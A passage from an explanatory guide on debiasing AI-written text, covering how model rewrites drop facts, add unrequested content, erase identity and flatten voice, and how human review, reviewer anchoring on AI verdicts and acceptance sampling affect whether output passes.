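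Across the essays, the models' edits shifted the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The researchers measured this by comparing embeddings, which can also change when only the style does, so the example of the reversed argument is clearer evidence of changed meaning than the average shift.

A reviewer can catch many of these errors by reading the draft and the rewrite side by side. Names, numbers, quotations, reasons and words such as "not" are worth checking separately, because a small change to any of them can alter what a sentence claims. Quotations are especially at risk if the prompt treats biased quotations as bias to remove, as it did in Kuo and colleagues' crime-news tool. The reviewer can use the five questions in the table as a checklist.

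Evidence from 2024 suggests that another model is a poor substitute for this check. Schlicht and colleagues had the three chatbots grade the rewrites on the same five questions. On whether the facts were intact, the chatbots' agreement with the editors (kappa) was between −0.01 and 0.03, no better than chance. The chatbots gave top grades for accuracy where the editors often found facts missing.

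### Invented content

Additions can be harder to judge than losses, because an added detail may be true. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked 48 of GPT-4's rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14, but no false facts. Most of the additions were hedges or an unneeded second side of an argument. In one rewrite, GPT-4 advised readers to check their operating system's documentation. In another, it described a photographer as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral than the original "noted".

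In the news study, Llama 2 changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but was not in the original sentence, so the model had probably memorised it from its training data. An editor would have to look it up before publishing, because the wording doesn't show whether the model memorised a fact or invented it.

Rewriting a reference letter is more likely to add praise. When Soundararajan and Delany had GPT-4o rewrite biographies without templates, it added that an orthopedic surgeon was "highly skilled" and a nurse practitioner was "dedicated". Such words often appear on lists of gendered language, so the rewriting may have added new gender cues. The manager would also be making these judgments in her own name if she signed the letter.

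GenWriter's placeholders make some missing facts visible. The method rewrote a sentence saying that a surgeon's patients rate her highly to include "an average of [Rating] stars out of [Total]". A reviewer will notice the brackets and can fill them in or delete the phrase. But the method also made unmarked changes, such as replacing a surgeon's "advanced training" in spinal surgery with "expertise".

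The prompt can forbid additions. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) rewrites sentences from Dutch policy documents with a prompt that requires the smallest possible edits and forbids new facts, people, organisations, numbers and causal claims. The model must also return a note on its one or two main edits. A reviewer can start from the note but should also compare the texts, because the note may omit unintended changes. Software that highlights every added word makes the comparison quick, and the manager can then check each new claim against her own notes.

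A reviewer needs to know the subject to spot errors that rewriting introduces. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models for their edits. Experienced editors could make the models' text follow Wikipedia's rules, but newcomers had trouble judging it. Elena's manager, who knows her work, is better placed than an outside reviewer to spot an invented achievement.

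### Erased identity

A model can also remove bias by removing any mention of the person's identity. Suppose a biography describes a deaf lawyer who founded a legal advice centre for deaf clients "despite her disability". Deleting that phrase removes the pity, but if the model also deletes "deaf", readers can no longer tell who the centre serves or why she founded it.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) examines how researchers use the word "erasure" for this kind of harm. In one of the papers it discusses, erasure seems to include treating some identities, or identity in general, as too risky to mention. The analysis also covers whose identity is missing and what the text could have contained instead. These details help in judging individual cases, because leaving out an identity is sometimes right. Elena's children do not belong in a reference letter, but the lawyer's deafness is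 part of her professional story.

Few studies measure erasure after debiasing. The closest evidence is about writers' identities. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 rewrote texts by people whose gender and politics the researchers knew. Classifiers that predicted these traits from style then predicted "male" slightly more often than before the rewriting, and "Democrat" much more often, even for Republicans. These are changes in classifier predictions, and human readers may not notice a difference in the style.

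A reviewer who sees only the rewritten biography can't tell that the word "deaf" was removed, so she needs the original next to it. A program can also count terms for each group before and after rewriting, as with filtering. If "deaf" disappears from half of the biographies while "female" stays in nearly all of them, the model is treating deafness as a problem to remove. Someone should then read a sample to find out which deletions were justified.

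### Flattened voice and dialect

Even when a rewrite keeps the facts, it may no longer sound like the person who wrote the original. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, such as Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. When the models were asked to improve a story but keep its meaning, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31%, first-person pronouns fell by 9%, and the number of commas rose by 67%. Words that give reasons, such as "because", also became rarer. All three models shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction, although GPT-5.4 changed the stories much less than the other two.

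In one story, "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9". Together, small changes like this made the stories more alike. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32% on average. The instruction worked well for some features, and GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the authors had. But it did little to prevent the loss of first-person pronouns.

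Transcribed speech lost more contractions than any other kind of text, which suggests that rewriting could also make dialect more standard. Direct evidence is limited, and the nearest studies concern people writing in a second language. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) describes a Chinese student's essay on a smoking ban that argued openly from a personal point of view until the models' revisions made it impersonal and academic. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting weakened the traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The experiment used one model to rewrite every abstract, so it shows the most that such tools might do rather than their present effect.

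Detectors flag some dialects too often, and the rewriting model may then turn the flagged text into standard English. This could make every character in a story sound the same. To check for this, a reviewer can read the dialogue aloud or ask someone who speaks the dialect to do so. For letters, a reviewer can compare the rewrite with something the manager wrote herself, and count contractions and first-person pronouns to see roughly how much the style has changed.

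### How much editing to allow

The simplest protection against all these losses is to change less, but a model that changes too little leaves the bias in place. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, measured both effects on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported as not neutral. The models rewrote each sentence either without any rules or with those parts of the neutrality policy that applied to it. A model then judged whether the problem was gone and rated from 1 to 5 how well the rewrite preserved the content:

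| Model and prompt | Problems fixed | Content preserved (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, no rules | 32.7% | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4, matching rules | 68.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3 30B, no rules | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3 30B, matching rules | 64.5% | 3.70 |

With the rules, both models fixed many more problems but preserved less of the content. Without them, Qwen3 scored a nearly perfect 4.94 for preservation but fixed almost nothing, so the preservation score can be misleading on its own.

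Small models trained on editors' corrections seem to remove bias while changing little else. In *AutoJourn* (2026), a tool for generated news, two such models produced text that closely matched neutral reference versions, and a detector's bias scores fell by 82 to 85%. The T5 model in the news study had similar training and also changed little, but the editors found only 34% of its rewrites fully unbiased. The models and test texts differed, so the results do not directly conflict, but a large fall in a detector's score is weaker evidence than an editor's judgment. In *UnBias-Plus*, the fine-tuned model removed more bias, preserved unbiased text better and invented less, but its edits to individual passages were less precise.

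*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) provides more direct evidence because models wrote the original texts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large produced messages about climate change in matched pairs whose audiences differed only in gender or age group. A small Qwen model suggested rewrites to make the two messages in a pair more alike. The system accepted a rewrite only if a model judge rated the difference as smaller and the new text kept enough of the original wording. A separate model, which was not used to choose the rewrites, then rated the difference between the messages from 0 to 3.

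One method tried rewriting each message in a pair in turn and accepted at most one of the rewrites. It edited 39.3% of the age pairs and lowered the average difference by 0.026 points, or about 0.07 points per edited pair. This is a very small gain on a scale that runs to 3. The method reduced the difference more than a simpler one that always edited the same side, mainly because it edited more pairs, but this also meant that content could change in more of them.

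Islam also tested whether messages with closer scores on a formula would seem more alike to a judge. The formula scores how assertive, certain and commanding a message is, partly from word lists. Shrinking the gap in this score led two separate model judges to rate the messages as more different. The judges rated warmth as well as assertiveness, certainty and force. A pipeline that keeps rewriting until its own score improves could therefore lose some of the original content and widen the difference it is meant to remove.

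## Setting up the human check

After the model rewrites Elena's letter, her manager has to find any stereotype it left in, any fact it dropped and any praise it invented. The manager's success depends partly on what she knows and partly on choices the team made in advance, such as how it defined bias for her and whether she sees the model's assessment before making her own.

### Who reviews

Crowdworkers, whom companies and researchers hire online for short tasks, are the easiest reviewers to find in large numbers. But they don't know Elena or her job, and fluent wording may sway them, which is perhaps why they preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those of Wikipedia editors. A subject expert can judge whether a claim is true or plausible. A member of the group described may notice a pitying phrase that others miss, or recognise that a phrase others would delete is harmless.

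In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how much raters' group membership affects their toxicity ratings. They took 2,520 machine-generated statements about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. They then added versions set in short invented conversations, for a total of 6,822 posts. They had 828 people living in the United States rate how toxic the posts would be to the group discussed, with three raters from that group and three from outside it for each post.

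Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Some of this disagreement would occur even between two panels of three from the same group, but the two sets of ratings differed by more than chance would explain. Non-members called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. The pattern reversed for posts about Asian people, where non-members more often passed posts that Asian raters considered toxic. A panel of non-members could therefore delete harmless text about one group and approve insulting text about another.

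Verdicts also changed when raters saw a post as part of a conversation. Some statements about Muslims, women and Black people seemed harmless alone but toxic in context. For the other groups, context more often made a post seem harmless. A reviewer should therefore see the whole letter and know its purpose, even if the detector flagged only one sentence.

One member of a group can't speak for all of it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, warns that a simple split between members and outsiders misses the range of views within a group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. For less socially charged tasks, such as rating sentiment, demographic traits don't consistently explain why raters disagree. A team checking stories about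 deaf characters should therefore recruit several deaf reviewers, but may not need them to check whether a rewrite kept all the dates.

A reviewer's attitude to AI matters too, even when the right answer is a number. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Among the about 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, the more sceptical ones were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, so choosing reviewers who doubt the tool may help more than paying them for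 accuracy.

### How many reviewers per text

A reference letter usually has one reviewer, but a story that thousands of schoolchildren will read may justify a panel. The panel then needs a rule for combining its verdicts. Suppose that each of five reviewers misses a certain stereotype 30% of the time and wrongly objects to 5% of fair texts, and that they judge independently (invented figures):

| Objections needed to stop a text | Biased texts the panel misses | Fair texts the panel stops |
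|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.2% | 23% |
| Three of five | 16% | 0.1% |

A low threshold suits a collection in which a false alarm only leads to a second look. A majority rule saves work, but the people best placed to judge can be outvoted. If two deaf reviewers find a story demeaning and three hearing reviewers don't, the story passes.

The team shouldn't expect reviewers to always agree. In the *ModelCitizens* data, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

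### Training and definitions

Reviewers need the definition of bias and the target that the team chose for its baseline, with examples of texts that should pass and texts that shouldn't. If they are told only to "check for bias", one reviewer may look for slurs while another looks for groups that are never shown as leaders.

Giving reviewers written rules may not be enough. Participants in the emissions experiment completed a three-screen tutorial and two worked examples, and the rules stayed at the bottom of every screen. They corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of those with errors they could find only by understanding the rules.

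Reviewing a letter probably has the same easy and hard parts. Anyone can spot a misspelt name, and most people would question the remark about Elena's children. Noticing that a letter praises only her warmth is harder, because each sentence looks fine on its own and the reviewer has to know and apply the distinction between communal and agentic language. Training time is best spent on cases like this, with feedback after each answer.

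### What trained panels can miss

Exam boards have a similar problem, because a question can be unfair to some test takers without looking unfair. Reviewers read the questions for bias, and statisticians then look for differential item functioning (DIF), where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. In an invented example, among test takers with the same overall score, 70% of those who grew up with baseball correctly answer a reading question about it, compared with 50% of the others. The gap suggests that the question partly measures knowledge of baseball.

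On one high-stakes English test, human reviewers checked all the questions for fairness, but both the human-written and AI-written ones still showed differential item functioning (DIF), so the reviewers had evidently missed some problems. The two kinds of questions showed similar amounts of DIF overall, but the amounts differed for some groups of test takers.

Reviewers can also find problems that statistics miss. A question may contain an insensitive stereotype and still be equally difficult for men and women, so test questions need both DIF analysis and human review. Letters likewise need to be checked for bias both in each text and across the set.

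### When reviewers see the model's verdict

A detector's verdict can draw a reviewer's attention to a sentence she would have missed, but she may also adopt it without judging for herself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of model suggestions with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. For each quote, participants chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote under each of these conditions:

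- a control condition without suggestions
- GPT-4's labels in a list under the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the participants had also chosen:

| Participants who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
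| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Full agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. Participants accepted most of the tags even though they had been told that the tags came from AI.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

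F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 if the model's labels match the answer key exactly, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.67 give an F1 of 0.50. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the answer key came from people who had worked without suggestions, and 0.79 when it came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose only because the answer key was closer to them. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its own suggestions had influenced the key.

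Such a shift can change what a team concludes from its data. Without suggestions, the participants applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, making it the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A team that uses a detector to help count stereotypes in its letters could get a similarly distorted total.

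Participants took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But they felt more confident with the suggestions and believed they understood the task better. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that she has checked a text well.

The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because there was no expert answer key and GPT-4 may have found themes that the participants would have overlooked. The participants were also crowdworkers labeling themes in conversations, not judging bias. Elena's manager, who knows her and signs the letter, might hold to her own opinion more firmly than they did.

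Even so, high agreement among reviewers who have seen the model's suggestions is weak evidence of quality, although researchers usually treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Five people who judge independently can correct one another's mistakes, as in the invented panel above. If all five follow the model's verdict, they will agree completely but miss whatever the model misses, and their approval will add no information to that verdict.

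Experts also anchor on suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and anchoring was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway to the AI's estimate is reasonable if its estimates are good, so the weight alone doesn't show whether people are learning sensibly or trusting the AI too much. To find out, researchers have to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong or biased.

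### When the advice is biased

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated advice on hiring. In their study, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each round included two White men, two equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified man. The applicants' names and memberships, such as a position in a student association, indicated their race.

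Participants had four minutes to choose three applicants for interview, so anyone who chose only qualified applicants had to favor one group by two to one. They first chose without AI and then did three rounds with recommendations, one balanced and two biased to different degrees. The researchers analysed 1,526 rounds. These are their estimates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

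| Advice | AI favored White applicants | People favored White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups equally without advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They showed little resistance even to strongly biased advice. Every applicant the AI recommended was qualified, so no single recommendation looked wrong. Reviewers miss bias that appears only across a set of letters for the same reason.

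A low opinion of the advice only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who called the recommendations poor, strong bias towards the other group still lowered the chance of favoring White applicants for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, strong bias that matched familiar stereotypes (White applicants for high-status jobs, others for low-status ones) changed choices by only 4 points on average, while equally strong bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. If reviewers of text behave similarly, they may notice an ordinary stereotype but miss a debiasing step that has overcorrected.

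The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who contradicted the stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and test scores didn't predict people's choices, so the remedy is promising but unproven. The participants were also recruited online and weren't professional recruiters, and they chose between applicants instead of reading text for bias.

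The influence of biased advice can continue after the advice stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task went on making its errors without it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same kind of task to test warnings. Participants had to classify pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They practised with feedback and had to pass a short test before they could start. The AI was then wrong about every picture with one particular mixture of cells, 10 pictures out of 60. In a second phase, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI. These are their error rates on the mixture that the AI always got wrong:

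| Experiment | What participants had | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | AI, no information about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
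| 3 | No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The general warning, which said that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, reduced errors by almost half in the second experiment, averaged over two versions of the task. In the third experiment, which repeated the procedure, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had seen the warning no longer did significantly worse than those who had never had AI, while people who had not seen it still did. In the first experiment, the phrase "20% wrong" seemed to work better than the equivalent "80% correct", but the difference between these groups was not significant.

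People without AI were wrong only 4% of the time, so those with AI had the skill to do the task and made most of their errors because of its advice. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants with AI even reported noticing that it made mistakes. A warning takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but a team can't rely on it to keep reviewers from being swayed by an AI verdict on the screen.

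### Approving, editing or scoring

What reviewers have to do to reject something affects how often they reject it. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the other group's because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

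A manager who has to rewrite every sentence she objects to in Elena's letter will probably object less often. She could instead mark a sentence with one click and decide later how to fix it. Making it easier to object leads to more unnecessary objections, but rechecking a fair sentence is better than sending a biased letter.

Approval alone leaves no record of what the reviewer considered. Editing lets her repair the text, but her own wording can introduce bias, as it did for the students who wrote career plans without AI. Scores help the team compare versions or groups, as long as every point on the scale is defined. The reviewer can score or mark the text before editing it, so that the team has a record of her judgment of the model's output.

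The reviewer needs the original letter to check for lost content, but if she reads it first, any version without the remark about Elena's children may seem acceptable by comparison. The software could therefore show her the rewritten letter alone and ask whether anything in it is biased. It could then show both versions side by side so she can check the facts, and reveal the model's verdict last. This order is inferred from experiments on other tasks, so a team should try it on a small batch before adopting it.

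### How well the safeguards are supported

Of the available safeguards, having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's verdict has the most evidence behind it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading user reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews. The influence of the reviews didn't depend on the order. People who read the evidence first therefore seem less influenced by the AI's interpretation of it.

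Judging first doesn't completely remove the AI's influence, since the pathology experts moved about halfway towards the AI after committing to their own estimates. But it lets the team use the independent answer to measure how well the detector works and the revised answer to decide what happens to the letter.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, annotators make their own judgments before they see the model's, and an expert then reviews cases where they disagree. The model found some clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian comment that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. A reviewer who judges first can therefore still benefit from the model's help, but she has to read every text without it first, so she loses much of the time a detector might have saved.

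A second safeguard is to hide from reviewers which text is the original and which is the rewrite, and to vary their order. But this masking does little to reduce anchoring if reviewers can see the model's verdict, since Schroeder's participants accepted GPT-4's labels whether or not they were attributed to AI. Masking also works only for people who haven't read the draft, so it suits an experiment with outside raters better than the manager's final check.

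To test the reviewers, the team mixes letters with known problems into the normal work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Engelhard et al. (1999) used a similar test for exam reviewers in *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*. They trained 39 serving members of a review committee and tested them on 75 items to see whether they could identify questions with various flaws.

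Planted texts that are easy to judge can identify people who aren't reading, but they can't detect anchoring. In the résumé experiment, the unqualified applicant was an attention check, and participants chose him in 15% of the rounds. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in an earlier test. Participants failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between the conditions, even though the suggestions had greatly changed their other answers.

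To detect anchoring, the team needs to plant test letters that contain subtle bias but that the model has wrongly cleared. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 such letters without seeing the model's verdict, and only 6 when the screen shows "no bias found", the verdict is making them miss bias. Reviewers should know that the work includes test letters, but not which ones they are, and someone has to remove those letters before any are sent.

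Keeping disagreements on record helps the team find errors later more than it prevents them. For each text, the team would store the final decision along with every reviewer's first verdict, their reasons and any background they have agreed to share. The record for the story that passed by three votes to two would then include both deaf reviewers' objections, and an editor could see that the panel had split by group.

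Such records can also improve the detector. Suvarna and colleagues trained two models on ratings by members of the groups concerned. One of them, based on Llama, agreed with such ratings 5.5% more often than the best existing tool did. The test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, which gave the new model an advantage. The team could not have trained the models this way if it had saved only the majority verdicts.

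## Deciding whether the output passes

Some bias remains after detection, rewriting and review. Before a team releases its texts, it has to estimate how many are still biased and decide whether that number is acceptable. It also needs a test for set-level bias, because counting biased texts does not detect it.

### How the errors add up

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 texts, and 200 of them are biased. The detector flags 160 of the biased texts and 80 neutral ones. Rewriting cleans 88 of the 160, which leaves 72. Reviewers read only the 240 flagged texts, and they catch and fix 60% of the 72, or about 43. They overlook the other 29, and they never see the 40 that the detector missed, so about 69 biased texts remain:

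share remaining = missed by detector + flagged × left by rewriting × missed by reviewers

This gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.344, or 69 of the 200. Without reviewers, 112 would remain. Even perfect reviewers would leave 40, because nobody reads the unflagged texts. The result depends on how much the reviewers catch and what they read:

| What the reviewers read | Biased texts left if they catch 60% | If they catch 30% |
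|---|---|---|
| The 240 flagged texts | 69 | 90 |
| The flagged texts and a random 190 of the 760 unflagged ones | 63 | 87 |
| All 1,000 texts | 45 | 78 |

The random sample removes only a few biased texts, but it lets the team estimate how many are left among the texts nobody has read. Reviewers who catch 60% of biased texts will find about 6 in the sample. Dividing 6 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 10 biased texts in the sample. The sample is a quarter of the unflagged texts, so multiplying by 4 gives an estimate of 40 for all of them. This estimate is rough because reviewers could easily find 2 or 11 by chance, which would change it to 13 or 73.

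### Blind spots that people and models share

These figures hold only if reviewers catch the biased texts the detector missed as often as they catch other biased texts. If the detector misses 20% of biased texts and reviewers miss 40%, multiplying the rates suggests that both miss 8%, or 16 of the 200. But both can miss a biased sentence that has no loaded words, so more than 16 may get through.

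*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) describes this problem in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays for a human reader. If some cancers are hard for both the software and the reader to see, both will miss the same cancer more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, even if they examine the X-rays separately. A less accurate tool can therefore be more useful if it finds what people overlook.

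The same thing can happen with text. Suppose that half of the biased texts contain an open stereotype, which the detector misses 5% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of the time. The other half are subtle, and the detector misses 35% of them and reviewers miss 70%. The average miss rates are still 20% and 40%, but 12.5% of the biased texts, or 25 of the 200, now get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two checkers with miss rates a and b:

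both miss = a × b + correlation × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, based on judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as deceptive answers and unsafe plans. If the team takes this as a starting point for a realistic correlation, both checkers in the example would miss the same 32 of the 200 texts, twice as many as multiplying their miss rates would give. Reviewers would then catch only 8 of the 40 texts that the detector missed. In the random sample they would find about 2 biased texts instead of 6, and the team would estimate that 13 are left among the unflagged texts when the true number is 40. To avoid this, the team should measure the reviewers' catch rate on planted texts that the detector has wrongly cleared.

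Showing reviewers the model's answers can make the overlap worse. In the same study, panels of three people were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Panels that saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions it got wrong. On the 120 questions about bias and fairness, however, help from a model raised the panels' overall accuracy by more than 30 points, so hiding the model's answers can also lower accuracy. These comparisons between panels don't prove cause and effect.

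Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. The errors of the two main models that Shi and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the correlation between human and model errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge factual claims, and found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim.

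Song (2026) reports more encouraging results in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which tested reviews of code and documents containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer as much as from using a different one.

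### Approving a batch from a sample

A team with 100,000 texts can't read them all. Manufacturers solve a similar problem with acceptance sampling, in which inspectors check a random sample to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. The buyer and supplier settle the acceptable failure rate before any inspection, as expected under the military purchasing rules described in *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST.

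Suppose reviewers read 300 texts and find no biased ones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009), an industrial standard, gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

upper limit = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1 ÷ sample size)

At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the share of biased texts is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99% when a sample of 300 contains none. This is because if 1% of the texts were biased, a sample of that size would contain none of them only about 5% of the time. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the sample size and gives almost the same answer.

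The formula is valid only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, the limit must be divided by 0.6, which raises it to 1.7%, and if they catch 30%, it rises to 3.3%. Reviewers who catch 60% would need to read 498 texts without finding a failure to support a limit of 1%. Under the standard, a miss rate below 20% is tolerable, so reviewers who miss 40% need better training as well as a larger sample. The standard also requires someone to confirm that every reported failure is real, because even a modest rate of false alarms would produce at least one reported failure in almost every sample of 300.

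The sample should go to people who have not reviewed the texts, because earlier reviewers will probably overlook the same problems again. In the invented example, 6.9% of the finished texts are biased. New reviewers who catch 60% of the biased texts would find about 12 in a sample of 300, and the batch would clearly fail.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good batches. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a batch passes only 22% of the time, even with perfect reviewers. Reading 775 texts and allowing up to three failures gives the same protection against a rate of 1% and raises the chance of passing to 46%. When a sample contains failures, the team should report a range. Three failures in 300 is a rate of 1%, but the exact method in NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

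Sampling cannot show that a batch contains no bias. According to ASTM, a team has to read at least 95% of the texts to be 95% confident that none is biased. A sample may also include too few texts about a small group to estimate that group's failure rate precisely. If only 15 of the 300 texts are about disabled people and none of them is biased, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. A team can draw extra texts about small groups and report those results separately.

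A model can count failures in far more texts than people can, but its errors distort the count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from medical testing:

true rate = (flagged rate + share of neutral texts passed − 1) ÷ (share of biased texts caught + share of neutral texts passed − 1)

In the example, the detector flags 24% of the drafts, catches 80% of the biased ones and passes 90% of the neutral ones. The formula gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20, which is the true share of biased drafts. After rewriting, however, many of the texts that are still biased are the kind the detector misses. Suppose it now flags 36 of the 112 biased texts and 89 of the 888 neutral ones. With the old error rates, the formula gives 3.6%, but the true rate is 11.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the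 same error rates for both sets of texts can even reverse a comparison. The team therefore has to measure the detector's errors again on rewritten texts.

### Testing for set-level bias

The separate test for set-level bias starts with matched prompts. The team saves the raw drafts and runs every one through the whole pipeline, including the human check. It then scores both versions with the baseline measure. If women's letters are 8 points less agentic than men's before processing and 3 points less after, the pipeline has narrowed the gap by 5 points.

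The number of letters depends on the smallest gap the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% threshold, the standard formula is:

letters per group = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

Here d is the gap divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the agentic share has a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gap of 10 points (d = 0.5) takes 63 letters per group, and detecting a gap of 4 points (d = 0.2) takes about 390. Detecting a change of the same size between the drafts and the rewrites takes up to twice as many letters, but fewer if each rewrite stays close to its draft.

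With too few texts, a biased pipeline can look fair. Hossain and colleagues had about 20 essays per gender in each condition, so they could detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The gap under their neutral instruction was 0.22, which was not significant, and they attribute this to the small sample rather than to an absence of bias. A team should therefore set a limit, such as 4 points, and pass the pipeline only if the whole 95% range lies within it. With 390 letters per group, the margin in the example is about 2.8 points either way, so a measured gap of 1 point would pass but a gap of 2 points would not.

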